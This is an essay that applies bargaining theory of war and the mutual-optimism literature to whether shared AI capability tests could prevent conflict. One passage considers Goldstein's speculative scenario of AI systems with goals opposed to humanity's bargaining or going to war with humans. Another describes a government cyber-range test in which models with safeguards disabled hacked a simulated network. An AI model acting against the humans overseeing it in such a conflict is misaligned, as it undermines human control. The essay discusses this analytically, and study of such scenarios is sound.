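# Capability evaluations and the prevention of conflict: can shared measurement of AI stop bargaining from breaking down?

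## Why do rivals sometimes fight when both would gain from a deal?

The bargaining model of war, a theory from international relations, tries to explain why some disputes end in violence when most do not. In the model, two sides want the same thing, such as territory, money or influence, and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so whatever division a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand.

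Political scientists developed the model for states. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it, partly because AI systems are becoming part of states' military strength, and partly because some of these writers expect that AI systems could one day be parties to a conflict themselves. In both settings, it is hard to know how strong the other side is. A natural suggestion is to test the AI systems and show both sides the results, to reduce the guesswork about who would win. Whether that could prevent a war depends on why wars happen.

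### War as a costly lottery

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon models two sides, A and B, disputing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins, and both amounts are greater than zero.

The winner of a war gets the whole prize and the loser gets nothing, but both sides lose something by fighting. A's expected value from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB.

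Now suppose the two sides agree on a peaceful division that gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A does better from the deal than from war if x is greater than p − cA. B does better if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x being less than p + cB. Any x between p − cA and p + cB therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting. This interval is the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, exactly the amount that the war would have destroyed, and since both costs are positive it cannot be empty. (Where the formula runs below 0 or above 1, the range simply stops there.)

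In Fearon's example, two players can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole 100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player, so neither should accept less than 30. Any split from 31/69 to 69/31 leaves both better off than war would. With the prize scaled to 1, the probability of winning (p) is 0.5, each player's cost is 0.2, and the range of acceptable splits runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

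Both sides can still gain from a deal when the odds are uneven. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B, so A's share in a deal would have to lie between 60 and 100 dollars. The range has moved in A's favour, but it is still 40 dollars wide. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, a short teaching text, states the general result that some range exists as long as war is costly, whatever the exact costs and odds.

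Fearon measures each side's cost of war, c, relative to how much that side values the prize, so a side that cares little about what is in dispute has a high c even if the war would do it little damage. A side with a low c will bear a great deal before it concedes, which is roughly what people mean by resolve.

The derivation assumes that both sides accept there is some true p, even if neither knows it. It also assumes that neither side is too fond of gambling, because a leader who prefers a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half might reject every deal on offer. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and two risk-averse sides would have such deals even if fighting did them no harm.

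A deal also requires a prize that can be divided, and some prizes seem indivisible. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the candidates presumably could not share it. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he finds this less convincing than his other explanations because the sides can usually add money, bring in a second issue or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Where leaders cannot make such arrangements, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is more often the obstacle than the prize itself.

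### What stops the deal

If there is always a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Each side may have expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose, but a deal in that range would have given both even more. The lack of a world government to stop states from attacking one another explains why war is possible, but not why anyone would choose something so wasteful.

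Fearon accepts that wars can happen because leaders are foolish, or because leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He regards the second possibility as very important in practice. He sets both aside to ask why two clear-headed sides, each bearing its own losses, would fail to agree, and he arrives at essentially two answers.

One reason is private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose that each player in the 100-dollar game believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each then values war at 70 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars gives both players 70. If the true odds are even, any split that gives each player between 30 and 70 dollars would still be better for both than war, but the players do not realise this. Political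 scientists call it *mutual optimism* when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. A little mutual optimism does not rule out a deal. If each player put its chances at 60 per cent, each would accept any share above 40 dollars, so an even split would satisfy both.

Fearon argues that rational rivals often can't usefully share what they know, even though each should realize that the other may know something it doesn't. A side that would get better terms by seeming strong will say it is strong whether or not this is true, and a side that relies on surprise will say nothing. An explanation of why they fight therefore has to include both the private information and, in Fearon's words, "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure."

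Rivals can have private information about their willingness to bear the losses of war, as well as about their strength. A and B might agree exactly on p and still fight because A underestimates B's resolve and demands more than B will give up.

Fearon's other answer is a *commitment problem*. The sides may know everything relevant, including which deals both would prefer to fighting, but they cannot rely on any of those deals because at least one side would later have a reason to break it and nobody could enforce it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, each has little reason to trust the other's promise not to.

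States may fight even when both would gain from a deal if whoever strikes first gains a large military advantage, or if the disputed territory would make its owner stronger. They may also fight when one side is growing stronger. The rising side cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, so the declining side may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Such a war can break out even when both sides agree on who is stronger and by how much.

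Whether measurement can help prevent a war depends largely on which of these problems is at work. Better information can settle a disagreement about p, the probability that one side would win, but it doesn't help rivals who, like the two gunslingers, already know exactly how capable the other is.

### What a capability evaluation is

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a definition from philosophy: a system is capable of a task if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

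A clear example is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It describes a test of hacking ability on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the network strong security controls and, unlike in its earlier tests, planted no weak spot for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The models were told to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and received no further guidance.

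*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest models beat the test's network at the first attempt, though it had taken five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars.

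This is strong evidence about one ability in one setting, but it isn't enough to set a value for p. Zorz notes that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real target might well be harder to break into. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results, so the score may also understate what the models can do.

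AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards limit what the models do for the public, so leaving them on would have mixed up what the models can do with what they are willing to do. Researchers call the second of these *propensity*, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system "tends to do".

Even in ordinary work, a system's tendencies can keep it from doing what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but regularly doesn't choose the best allocation because it has a gender or age bias. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar abilities performed differently, and in predictable ways, when their tendencies differed. In the bargaining model, ability mainly affects p, though a system's tendencies can also affect how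 well it would fight. Capability evaluations are not designed to measure whether a side would keep an agreement, which depends much more on tendencies and incentives.

### Two pairs of rivals and one proposal

The bargaining model applies to AI in two ways. In the first, A and B are states that rely on AI for planning, intelligence or cyber operations, and each knows its own systems far better than its rival does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites military planning tools that companies have already built on language models. Following Fearon, it lists uncertainty and the inability to make credible commitments among the major causes of costly conflict.

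The other case, a conflict between humans and AI systems, is more speculative. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain. When power is comparable, Goldstein expects disagreement about p to be unusually likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war to learn from. One remedy Goldstein proposes is to measure those capabilities better.

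In its simplest form, the proposal for both pairs is that the rivals arrange a *shared evaluation*, a capability evaluation whose result both of them see and have reason to believe. Each revises its estimate of p using the same evidence, the two estimates converge, and the bargaining range reappears. Take the two players who each thought they had a 90 per cent chance of winning. If a test convinces both that the odds are even, each lowers its minimum demand from 70 dollars to 30, which leaves 40 dollars of room for a deal where there had been none. Fearon had already argued that if states could pool their private information, they would reach a common estimate and see bargains that both sides prefer to fighting.

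The condition about belief is hard to meet. AISI's results are public, but a government that distrusts Britain still has to decide how much weight to give a British institute's tests of an American company's models. The test could also favour one side. If it showed that A would win 80 per cent of the time, there would still be deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but B could get at most 40 dollars, when it had previously insisted on at least 70. The proposal also assumes that disagreements about p lead rivals to war, which political scientists dispute.

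## Do disagreements about relative strength cause wars?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known case that disagreements about relative strength cause wars. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he traced most wars to crises in which the two sides had "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". This is called the mutual optimism argument. The political scientists Slantchev and Tarar note in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2009) that what a state expects from a war depends on its troops, its allies, its economy and how long it thinks the fighting would last.

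A similar idea explains why wars end. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) describes a line of work, going back to Donald Wittman in 1979, in which rivals fight until their estimates of the outcome converge and then settle. If this is right, fighting helps bring those estimates together, as a shared evaluation would, but causes terrible suffering.

### How much disagreement it takes

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own chance at b. A will accept no share smaller than a − cA, and B will accept none smaller than b − cB. If these two minimum demands add up to more than the whole prize, no division can meet both. That happens when

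a + b > 1 + cA + cB.

Two correct estimates of the players' chances of winning would add up to 1. Optimism rules out a deal only if it pushes the total above 1 by more than the combined cost of war. In the 100-dollar game the costs add up to 0.4 of the prize, so the estimates have to total more than 1.4. Two players who each put their chances at 69 per cent could still find a deal, but two players at 71 per cent could not.

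When fighting costs little, much less disagreement is enough to prevent a deal. If it costs each side only 0.02, the two estimates need only add up to more than 1.04. Fey and Ramsay note that the two sides need not both think they will probably win. With costs this low, a side that gives itself a 40 per cent chance could fail to reach a deal with a rival that gives itself 65 per cent.

The range can empty in this way only if the two sides disagree about p. Fey and Ramsay point out in a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), that if the sides agree on p and are unsure only about each other's costs, there is always some deal that both prefer to war. War can still happen in that case if one side misjudges the other's resolve.

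### Where incompatible estimates come from

Two sides can reach incompatible estimates of their relative strength because at least one is biased, because they reason differently from the same facts, or because they know different facts.

Bias includes wishful thinking and national pride. Slantchev and Tarar observe that a leader who is certain of being stronger, and who thinks the enemy fails to see this, will learn nothing from the enemy's willingness to fight. Such a leader may even welcome a war as a way to show the enemy its mistake.

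Honest and careful people can also disagree because war is complicated. Two general staffs might study the same list of divisions, aircraft and railway lines and still expect different results. Fearon accepts that this happens but treats it as a limit on rationality, since two analysts with unlimited powers of reasoning would get the same answer from the same facts.

This view of rationality comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. The usual formal version assumes that everyone starts from a *common prior*, a shared set of probabilities, and comes to disagree only by learning different things. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two rational people share a prior and their current estimates are *common knowledge*, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows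 both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Suppose A expects to win with probability 0.7, then learns for certain that B, equally rational, also puts its own chance at 0.7. Each should ask what the other has seen that would make it so confident, and both should keep revising their estimates until they are compatible. They can do this without sharing their evidence, but they have to know each other's real estimates, and rivals have good reasons to lie about those.

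Private information is therefore the only possible source of mutual optimism between fully rational rivals. But real governments have all three problems at once. A shared evaluation supplies facts, so it should help most when rivals lack them, and less when a leader has already decided what the facts must mean.

### Why willingness to fight should be a warning

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper extends Aumann's reasoning. Even if rivals never announce their estimates, each can learn something about the other's estimate from whether it is willing to fight.

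They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled higher wins a dollar from the other, and each pays a small fee for playing. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might reason that a 4, 5 or 6 is better than average, so she should play with any of these. Bob might reason the same way.

But if Bob only plays with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline with a 4, and so should Bob. With only 5s and 6s left, a 5 can at best tie, so both should decline with a 5 too. Then only 6s remain, and every game is a tie that costs both players the fee. Two rational players therefore never play, whatever their numbers.

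Fey and Ramsay prove a general result that rules out war in equilibrium, meaning that no pair of strategies, each the best response to the other, ever leads to war. They assume that the two sides start with the same prior beliefs, process information rationally and can both tell when war is about to happen. They also assume that fighting starts only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can have a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the real balance of strength, but not on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.

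The core of the proof takes averages over all the situations in which the two sides would go to war. Let p be A's average chance of winning in those situations, x the average share A would get from settling, and cA and cB the costs of war to each side. A is willing to fight only if p is at least x + cA, and B only if 1 − p is at least 1 − x + cB. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB, which is impossible if war has any cost. Each side might be optimistic when it considers only its own secrets, but once it takes into account that the other side is also choosing war, it knows that they can't both be right to expect more from fighting than from settling.

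The result still holds if leaders ignore bad news in certain ways or fail to notice what silence implies. It can fail if a leader rules out the actual situation, or if the two sides start from different priors. So a government that refuses to believe it could lose can still go to war out of optimism.

### How optimism can lead to war anyway

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the assumptions, especially the assumption that either side can have peace whenever it likes. Bob can decline to play the dice game and Alice has to accept this, but in a crisis Alice can attack even if Bob wants peace.

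Slantchev and Tarar show the problem with Fey and Ramsay's model through an example without uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war would do each side damage worth a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. If the only available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the side with 0.2 would rather fight. In the model it can't, because its rival can put the settlement into effect by choosing to negotiate. The model predicts peace only because it forces one side to accept less than it could expect from war. Slantchev and Tarar remark that, in a world like this, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

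In their own model, the terms can change. A is unhappy with the current division, and B chooses a single offer to make. If A refuses it, they fight. A is either strong, with probability pH of winning a war, or weak, with a smaller probability pL. A knows which it is, while B believes that A is strong with probability q.

A will accept anything worth at least as much as war, so a strong A needs pH − cA and a weak A needs only pL − cA. B therefore has two sensible options. The high offer, pH − cA, guarantees peace but gives a weak A pH − pL more than it needs. The low offer, pL − cA, avoids that excess but leads to war if A is strong. That war leaves B worse off by cA + cB than the high offer would have, because B bears its own costs, cB, and loses the cA that a strong A would have conceded to avoid war.

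The low offer is worth the risk when its expected saving is at least as large as its expected loss:

(1 − q)(pH − pL) ≥ q(cA + cB).

Rearranged, this says that B gambles when q is at or below a threshold k, where

k = (pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cA + cB).

Suppose a strong A would win 80 per cent of the time, a weak A 40 per cent, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. The high offer is then 0.6, the low offer is 0.2, and k is 0.4/0.8, or one half. B makes the low offer whenever it thinks A is no more likely to be strong than weak. The value of k rises with the gap between the strong and weak types and falls as the losses from fighting grow.

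Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when q is at or below k, and A optimistic when A is strong. War then happens in exactly one of the four combinations.

| | A is weak (pessimistic) | A is strong (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|
| B is pessimistic (q > k) | Peace: B makes the high offer and A accepts | Peace: B makes the high offer and A accepts |
| B is optimistic (q ≤ k) | Peace: B makes the low offer and A accepts | War: B makes the low offer and A refuses |

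Fey and Ramsay anticipated a model like this one and raised a good objection to it. When A refuses the low offer, B learns that A is strong. B would then much rather raise its offer than fight, and it fights only because the model doesn't allow a second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that a phone call B always makes would be worthless. A weak A would also refuse, because it would expect refusal to bring a better offer and no war. B would then learn nothing about A's strength from a refusal and would have no reason to raise its offer. A's refusal is convincing only because it creates a real risk of war, which a weak A would not accept.

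They add that B may remain optimistic after a refusal if A could have more than two levels of strength. In one of their examples, A's chance of winning might be 25, 50 or 75 per cent. If A turns down the lowest offer, B may conclude that A's chance is probably 50 per cent and make an offer that A would also turn down if its chance were 75 per cent.

In this version of the theory, rivals can fight over a much smaller disagreement than Blainey's condition requires. With the numbers above, if B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is strong, B puts its own chance of winning at 0.44. If A is in fact strong, it puts its chance at 0.8. The estimates add up to 1.24, well short of the 1.4 needed to empty the bargaining range. Both sides would prefer a 60/40 split in A's favour to a war, and B knows that such a split would keep the peace for certain. B still risks war by offering less, because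 it thinks A is probably weak and will accept.

### What is left of the theory

In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay drop the assumption that either side can impose peace, so either side can start a war. They still conclude that mutual optimism is the wrong explanation for war.

Part of Fey and Ramsay's reply is about terminology. They doubt that it makes sense to call A optimistic, because A knows the true odds in the offer model. They also complain that Slantchev and Tarar define B's optimism by the same threshold, k, at which B starts to risk war. If optimism means "q is at or below k", then war requires optimism by definition. The complaint seems logically fair to me, and the 1.24 in the example supports it, because B's "optimism" in the model is not the kind that rules out a deal.

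Fey and Ramsay also test how fragile the table is. If A is even slightly unsure of B's strength, optimism and war no longer match exactly, because a weak A must then sometimes refuse B's offer and fight. But they acknowledge that these extra wars become vanishingly rare as A's uncertainty shrinks, so the table remains a good approximation when one side knows nearly everything.

Their more interesting examples have real uncertainty on both sides. In one, a new weapon has appeared, like poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. A country that can attack wins 90 per cent of the time against one that can do neither, but only 30 per cent against one that can only defend. All other match-ups are even. The existing division gives each side half, and either side can start a war at a small cost.

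Averaged over all possible rivals, a country with the offensive weapon and a country with only the defence each have about a 57 per cent chance of winning. If war's damage to each side is less than about 0.07, both types expect to gain from fighting, judging only by their own weapons. Yet only the country with the offensive weapon attacks. A country with only the defence reasons that its decision matters only if its rival isn't going to attack anyway. A rival that holds back must lack the offensive weapon, and the odds against such a rival are even, so attacking it would gain nothing. Two countries with only defences therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic, while a country with the offensive weapon attacks an unprepared one even though the unprepared country was never optimistic.

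War can break out even when nobody is optimistic. In a second example, one country in three has a hidden weakness, and a country without it beats a country with it 65 per cent of the time. All other fights are even. If war costs each side 0.1, no country expects to gain from fighting an average rival. Peace is one possible equilibrium. In another, every country without the weakness attacks, and war breaks out eight times in nine. Each attacker reasons that a rival without the weakness will attack anyway, so its own choice matters only against a rival with the weakness, which it would probably beat.

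Fey and Ramsay prove that in any game of the kind they study, where the settlement is fixed and either side can attack, some of the wars in an equilibrium must happen without mutual optimism. They compare mutual optimism to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in but one student alone can turn it on. They also prove that a single optimistic type of one country is enough to make some risk of war unavoidable, at least when the sides don't randomise their choices.

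Both camps therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Fey and Ramsay dispute the specific idea that wars happen because both sides expect to win, but they never claim that private information is harmless. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, war starts because B doesn't know how strong A is and takes a chance, and nothing in the later paper rules this out. This leaves a less symmetrical theory than Blainey's, in which private information can cause war even if only one side is badly informed about the other.

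The dice-game argument also depends on what a country can learn from its rival's willingness to fight. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends mutual optimism by arguing that countries find it very hard to work out their enemy's motives. If B prepares for war, A might take this as a sign that B is strong. But B might also be preparing because it thinks A has already decided to attack, in which case A has learned much less about its own chances.

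### Looking for the effect in real conflicts

Generals' confidence on the eve of a war is weak evidence that disagreements about relative strength cause wars. Generals may have been just as confident in crises that ended peacefully, and a confident government may be fighting for another reason. The First World War is the usual example of mutual optimism, but Fey and Ramsay point out that Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, described it as a preventive war, which Germany should fight before Russia grew too strong. That would make it a commitment problem rather than a disagreement about strength.

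Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that poor records are only part of the difficulty. If both sides can see a factor that makes one of them more likely to win, they will take it into account in their offers, and it won't cause a war. Whatever separates the crises that end in war from those that end in a deal must therefore have been hidden from at least one of the participants, and it is usually hidden from researchers too. In a statistical model, such causes end up in the *error term*, the part of the outcome that the measured variables don't explain. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular crisis led to war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

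Gartzke's example uses the 100-dollar game again. Each side has an even chance of winning and A's cost of war is 20 dollars, but only B knows its own cost, which is somewhere between zero and an upper limit of at most 50 dollars. A makes a single demand, and B fights if its cost is low and gives in if its cost is high. A therefore can't tell whether its demand will lead to war.

War and peace are not always equally likely in this game, although Gartzke says they are. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 dollars, A does best by demanding 65 dollars, and B fights only if its cost is below 15 dollars, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If the upper limit is 20 dollars instead, A does best by demanding 50, and there is no war. So nobody can predict which crisis will turn violent, but the share that do depends on how much the sides don't know, and researchers can study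 that.

Gartzke accepts that when some states can credibly reveal their costs, less uncertainty remains and war becomes less likely overall. He therefore sees promise in research that compares states by how well they can communicate, although it would still not show which of the remaining crises will end in war.

Some researchers have compared situations in which states had more or less private information. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), use secret alliances, since a state with a secret ally knows something about its own strength that its rival doesn't. They find that such private information was associated with a higher risk of conflict in the decades around 1900. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, in *Spying from Space* (2021), study reconnaissance satellites, which give states more information about their rivals, and find fewer serious military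 disputes involving states that had them.

Both findings fit the theory, but both could have other explanations. Governments may seek secret allies because they already expect a war. States with reconnaissance satellites tend to be rich and powerful, and some have nuclear weapons, so their rivals have other reasons to be careful. Satellites also make a surprise attack harder, which could prevent a war without changing anyone's estimate of who would win a long one. The satellite finding is closer to a shared evaluation, but a state with satellites can look for itself, while one that relies on a rival's test results also has to decide whether to believe them.

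## What would a shared capability test change?

Slantchev and Tarar's offer model can show what a shared evaluation would change, assuming for now that both sides believe the result. The only addition to the model is a test of A's strength, whose result both sides see before B makes its single offer.

Suppose a strong A wins a war with probability pH = 0.7, a weak A wins with probability pL = 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong A then rejects any offer below 0.6, and a weak A rejects any offer below 0.2. The threshold k is the highest probability B can assign to A being strong and still risk the low offer, which here is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

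### How a test prevents a war

Suppose A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and B knows these odds, so q = 0.5. Without a test, B offers 0.2 because q is below k. A weak A accepts and a strong A fights, so war occurs half the time.

A test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever type A is, would cut the risk of war from 0.5 to 0.05. In 100 crises like this one, A is strong in 50 and weak in 50. The test gives a "strong" result for 45 of the strong As and, by mistake, for 5 of the weak ones. After a "strong" result, B believes that A is strong with probability 45/50, or 0.9. That is above k, so B offers 0.6 and there is peace. After a "weak" result, B's belief drops to 0.1 and B offers 0.2. The 5 strong As with a false "weak" result refuse this and fight, so 5 of the 100 crises end in war.

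A test that is right only 60 per cent of the time does not make war less likely. A "strong" result raises B's belief that A is strong to 0.6 and a "weak" result lowers it to 0.4. Both are below the two thirds needed to change B's offer, so B offers 0.2 either way and war still happens half the time.

### How a test causes one

Suppose instead that B starts out more cautious, with q = 0.75. This is above the threshold, so without a test B offers 0.6 and peace is certain.

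In 100 of these crises, A is strong in 75 and weak in 25. The 90 per cent test gives a "weak" result for about 22.5 of the weak As and 7.5 of the strong ones. After a "weak" result, B therefore puts the probability that A is strong at 7.5/30, or 0.25, and switches to the low offer. This is a sensible gamble, since A is probably weak. But in about 7.5 of the 100 crises, a strong A is wrongly rated "weak" and goes to war over an offer that B would not have made without the test.

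The risk of war for both starting beliefs, at several levels of accuracy, is:

| B's belief before the test | No test | Right 55% of the time | Right 70% | Right 90% | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| q = 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 0 |

A perfect test removes this cause of war whatever B believed beforehand. If B would have gambled without a test, an imperfect one can only reduce the risk of war, but if B would have played safe, it can only increase it. In the second row, the 70 per cent test is the most dangerous because it is just convincing enough for B to act on its errors. B ignores the poor test, and the good test makes fewer mistakes.

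The figures also assume that B knows how accurate the test is. Suppose q is 0.75 and the test is right 55 per cent of the time. If B knows this, it ignores a "weak" result, and the risk of war is zero. But if B has been led to expect 90 per cent accuracy, it acts on the result, and the risk rises to about 34 per cent.

In the table, every war that follows a change in B's offer happens because a strong A got a "weak" result. The opposite mistake costs B money but doesn't cause a war. So the direction of a test's errors can matter more than their number. With q = 0.5, a test that always recognises a strong A but gives 40 per cent of weak As a "strong" result is right only 80 per cent of the time, yet it eliminates war. A "weak" result is then always correct, and after a "strong" result B believes A is strong with probability of about 0.71, which is enough for B to make the high offer. In AI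 testing it is easy to mistake a strong A for a weak one, because a capable system may do badly if the testers don't find out how to get the best from it.

### Who gets what the war would have destroyed

When a test prevents a war, it saves the 0.2 that would have been lost in fighting, and in this model B gets all of it. A strong A would get 0.6 from either war or the deal, so it gains nothing from proving its strength. B's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

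A test may leave a weak A much worse off. With q = 0.75 and no test, B would have treated A as strong and given it 0.6 of the prize. A perfect test cuts this to 0.2. There would have been no war even without the test, so its only effect is to move 0.4 of the prize from A to B.

B would welcome even the 90 per cent test in this situation. Its average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.475, although it now runs a 7.5 per cent risk of a war it could have avoided. B's support for testing A is therefore poor evidence that the test would make peace more likely.

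This uneven division comes from letting B make the only offer. If A could make a final demand after a perfect test, a strong A would ask for 0.8, B would accept, and the saving would go to A. Real negotiations probably end somewhere in between, but who has more bargaining power will affect who wants a test.

The design of the test matters too. A weak A would like the test that never misses a strong A, at least if B would otherwise gamble, because the occasional false "strong" result raises the weak A's average share from 0.2 to 0.36. Hennigs (2021), in *Conflict prevention by Bayesian persuasion*, studies a mediator who can choose how a test is designed. Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economics about how someone who controls evidence can design it to influence a decision. Hennigs's mediator produces information about the strength of both sides and commits to showing each side's result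 to its opponent. This lowers the probability of war, and the benefit goes to weak parties. A mediator who wants peace might not choose the most accurate test, and a government that suspected this might reasonably hesitate to rely on the mediator.

### Better intelligence and a higher risk of war

Before anyone proposed testing AI systems to prevent conflict, political scientists had found that information about a rival can make war more likely. In *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), Philip Arena and Scott Wolford model a government that decides how much to spend on weapons and how much on intelligence about its rival. Spending more on intelligence gives the government a more accurate, though still imperfect, signal of the rival's strength. They show that the government may rationally choose a level of spying that sometimes produces a signal that makes war more likely than if it had not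 spied at all.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) gets a similar result in a model with no choices about weapons or spying. A's chance of winning the war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A knows the value, while B receives one piece of news, such as the outcome of a skirmish. The news is more likely to be good for B when B's chance of winning the war is higher.

If war costs each side 0.1 and B has no news, B offers A only 0.1, and war follows 80 per cent of the time. After bad news, B triples its offer to 0.3. But the news also means that A is probably stronger than B had thought, so A is more likely to refuse even the larger offer, and the risk of war rises to 84 per cent. In Fey's model, bad news makes war more likely, even though B is better informed, whenever the total cost of war is below a quarter of the prize. B has an even chance of getting bad news.

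At these costs, good news lowers the risk to about 67 per cent, so the average over good and bad news is about 76 per cent, less than the original 80. Someone deciding whether to hold a test can't know the result in advance, so they should care about this average, and by that standard Fey's single piece of news is still worth having. The two-type example with q = 0.75 is a stronger warning, because there the average risk goes up.

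In 2003, William Reed had found that war becomes less likely when B's estimate of the odds becomes more precise but stays centred on the same value. Fey attributes the difference between their results to the fact that real news also moves the centre. B then changes its offer to suit the new estimate, and the new offer can carry a higher risk of war than the old one.

Fey proves that the risk of war goes to zero as B receives more independent pieces of news. But for any fixed number of pieces, the total cost of war can be low enough that any set of results containing some bad news leaves the risk higher than before. With five pieces of news and a total cost of war below about 0.12, B has at least a one in six chance of ending up in this position. A series of AI tests might take longer to help, since tests that share a flaw are not independent.

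### Why both sides need to see the result

In the offer model, A already knows its own strength, so only B learns from the result. But a government with a new AI system may not know how much the system would help it in a war. If it tested the system in secret, it could learn something its rival doesn't know, creating the imbalance of information that a shared test would remove.

With the original numbers and q = 0.5, if neither side knows which type A is, both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. War is then worth 0.4 to A on average, so B offers 0.4, A accepts, and there is peace. Now suppose A secretly takes a perfectly accurate test. If A is strong, it rejects 0.4 and fights, because war is worth 0.6 to it. If A is weak, it accepts 0.4, which is twice what it could expect from war. The secret test is worth 0.1 to A on average, but it raises the chance of war from zero to one half. If B had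 also seen the result, it would have offered 0.6 to a strong A and 0.2 to a weak A, and both would have accepted.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) examines the case where B anticipates secret tests. If the rival hasn't tested itself, B does best by offering just enough for it to accept. But that offer also gives the rival the most reason to test itself, since even a slightly surprising result could change its answer.

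How much A learns then depends on the price of a test. If testing is very expensive, A doesn't test itself and there is peace. If it is cheap, A always tests itself and B bargains accordingly, with some risk of war. Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk is highest in between, where A sometimes tests itself and B can't tell whether it has. When A's strength is very uncertain compared with the cost of war, B sometimes makes a low offer meant for an informed rival. A would accept this offer if it had tested itself and found that it was weak, but it goes to war if it hasn't tested itself and still expects to have average strength.

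This is a good reason to care both whether an evaluation is shared and whether each side knows the other has run one. Announcing a test while keeping its result secret would let B know that A is informed, but B would still have to guess what A had learned.

The fall of Constantinople in 1453 was a rough historical equivalent of a shared test. Europeans had disagreed about whether cannons could defeat strong fortifications, and the Ottomans settled the question by breaching the best walls in Europe with them. Tchaouchev's *Learning When to Fight* (2025), a separate paper with the same title, uses the slow spread of the news to test whether it affected war. Tchaouchev compiled data on 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe from 1443 to 1463 and used transport costs to estimate how exposed each place was to reports from Constantinople.

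Places one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about one fewer siege on average in the decade after the city fell. The difference was largest at first and faded as the news reached everyone. Tchaouchev argues that defenders who understood what cannons could do were more willing to surrender on terms. This fits the model's account of who gains, since the attackers got what they wanted without having to mount a siege.

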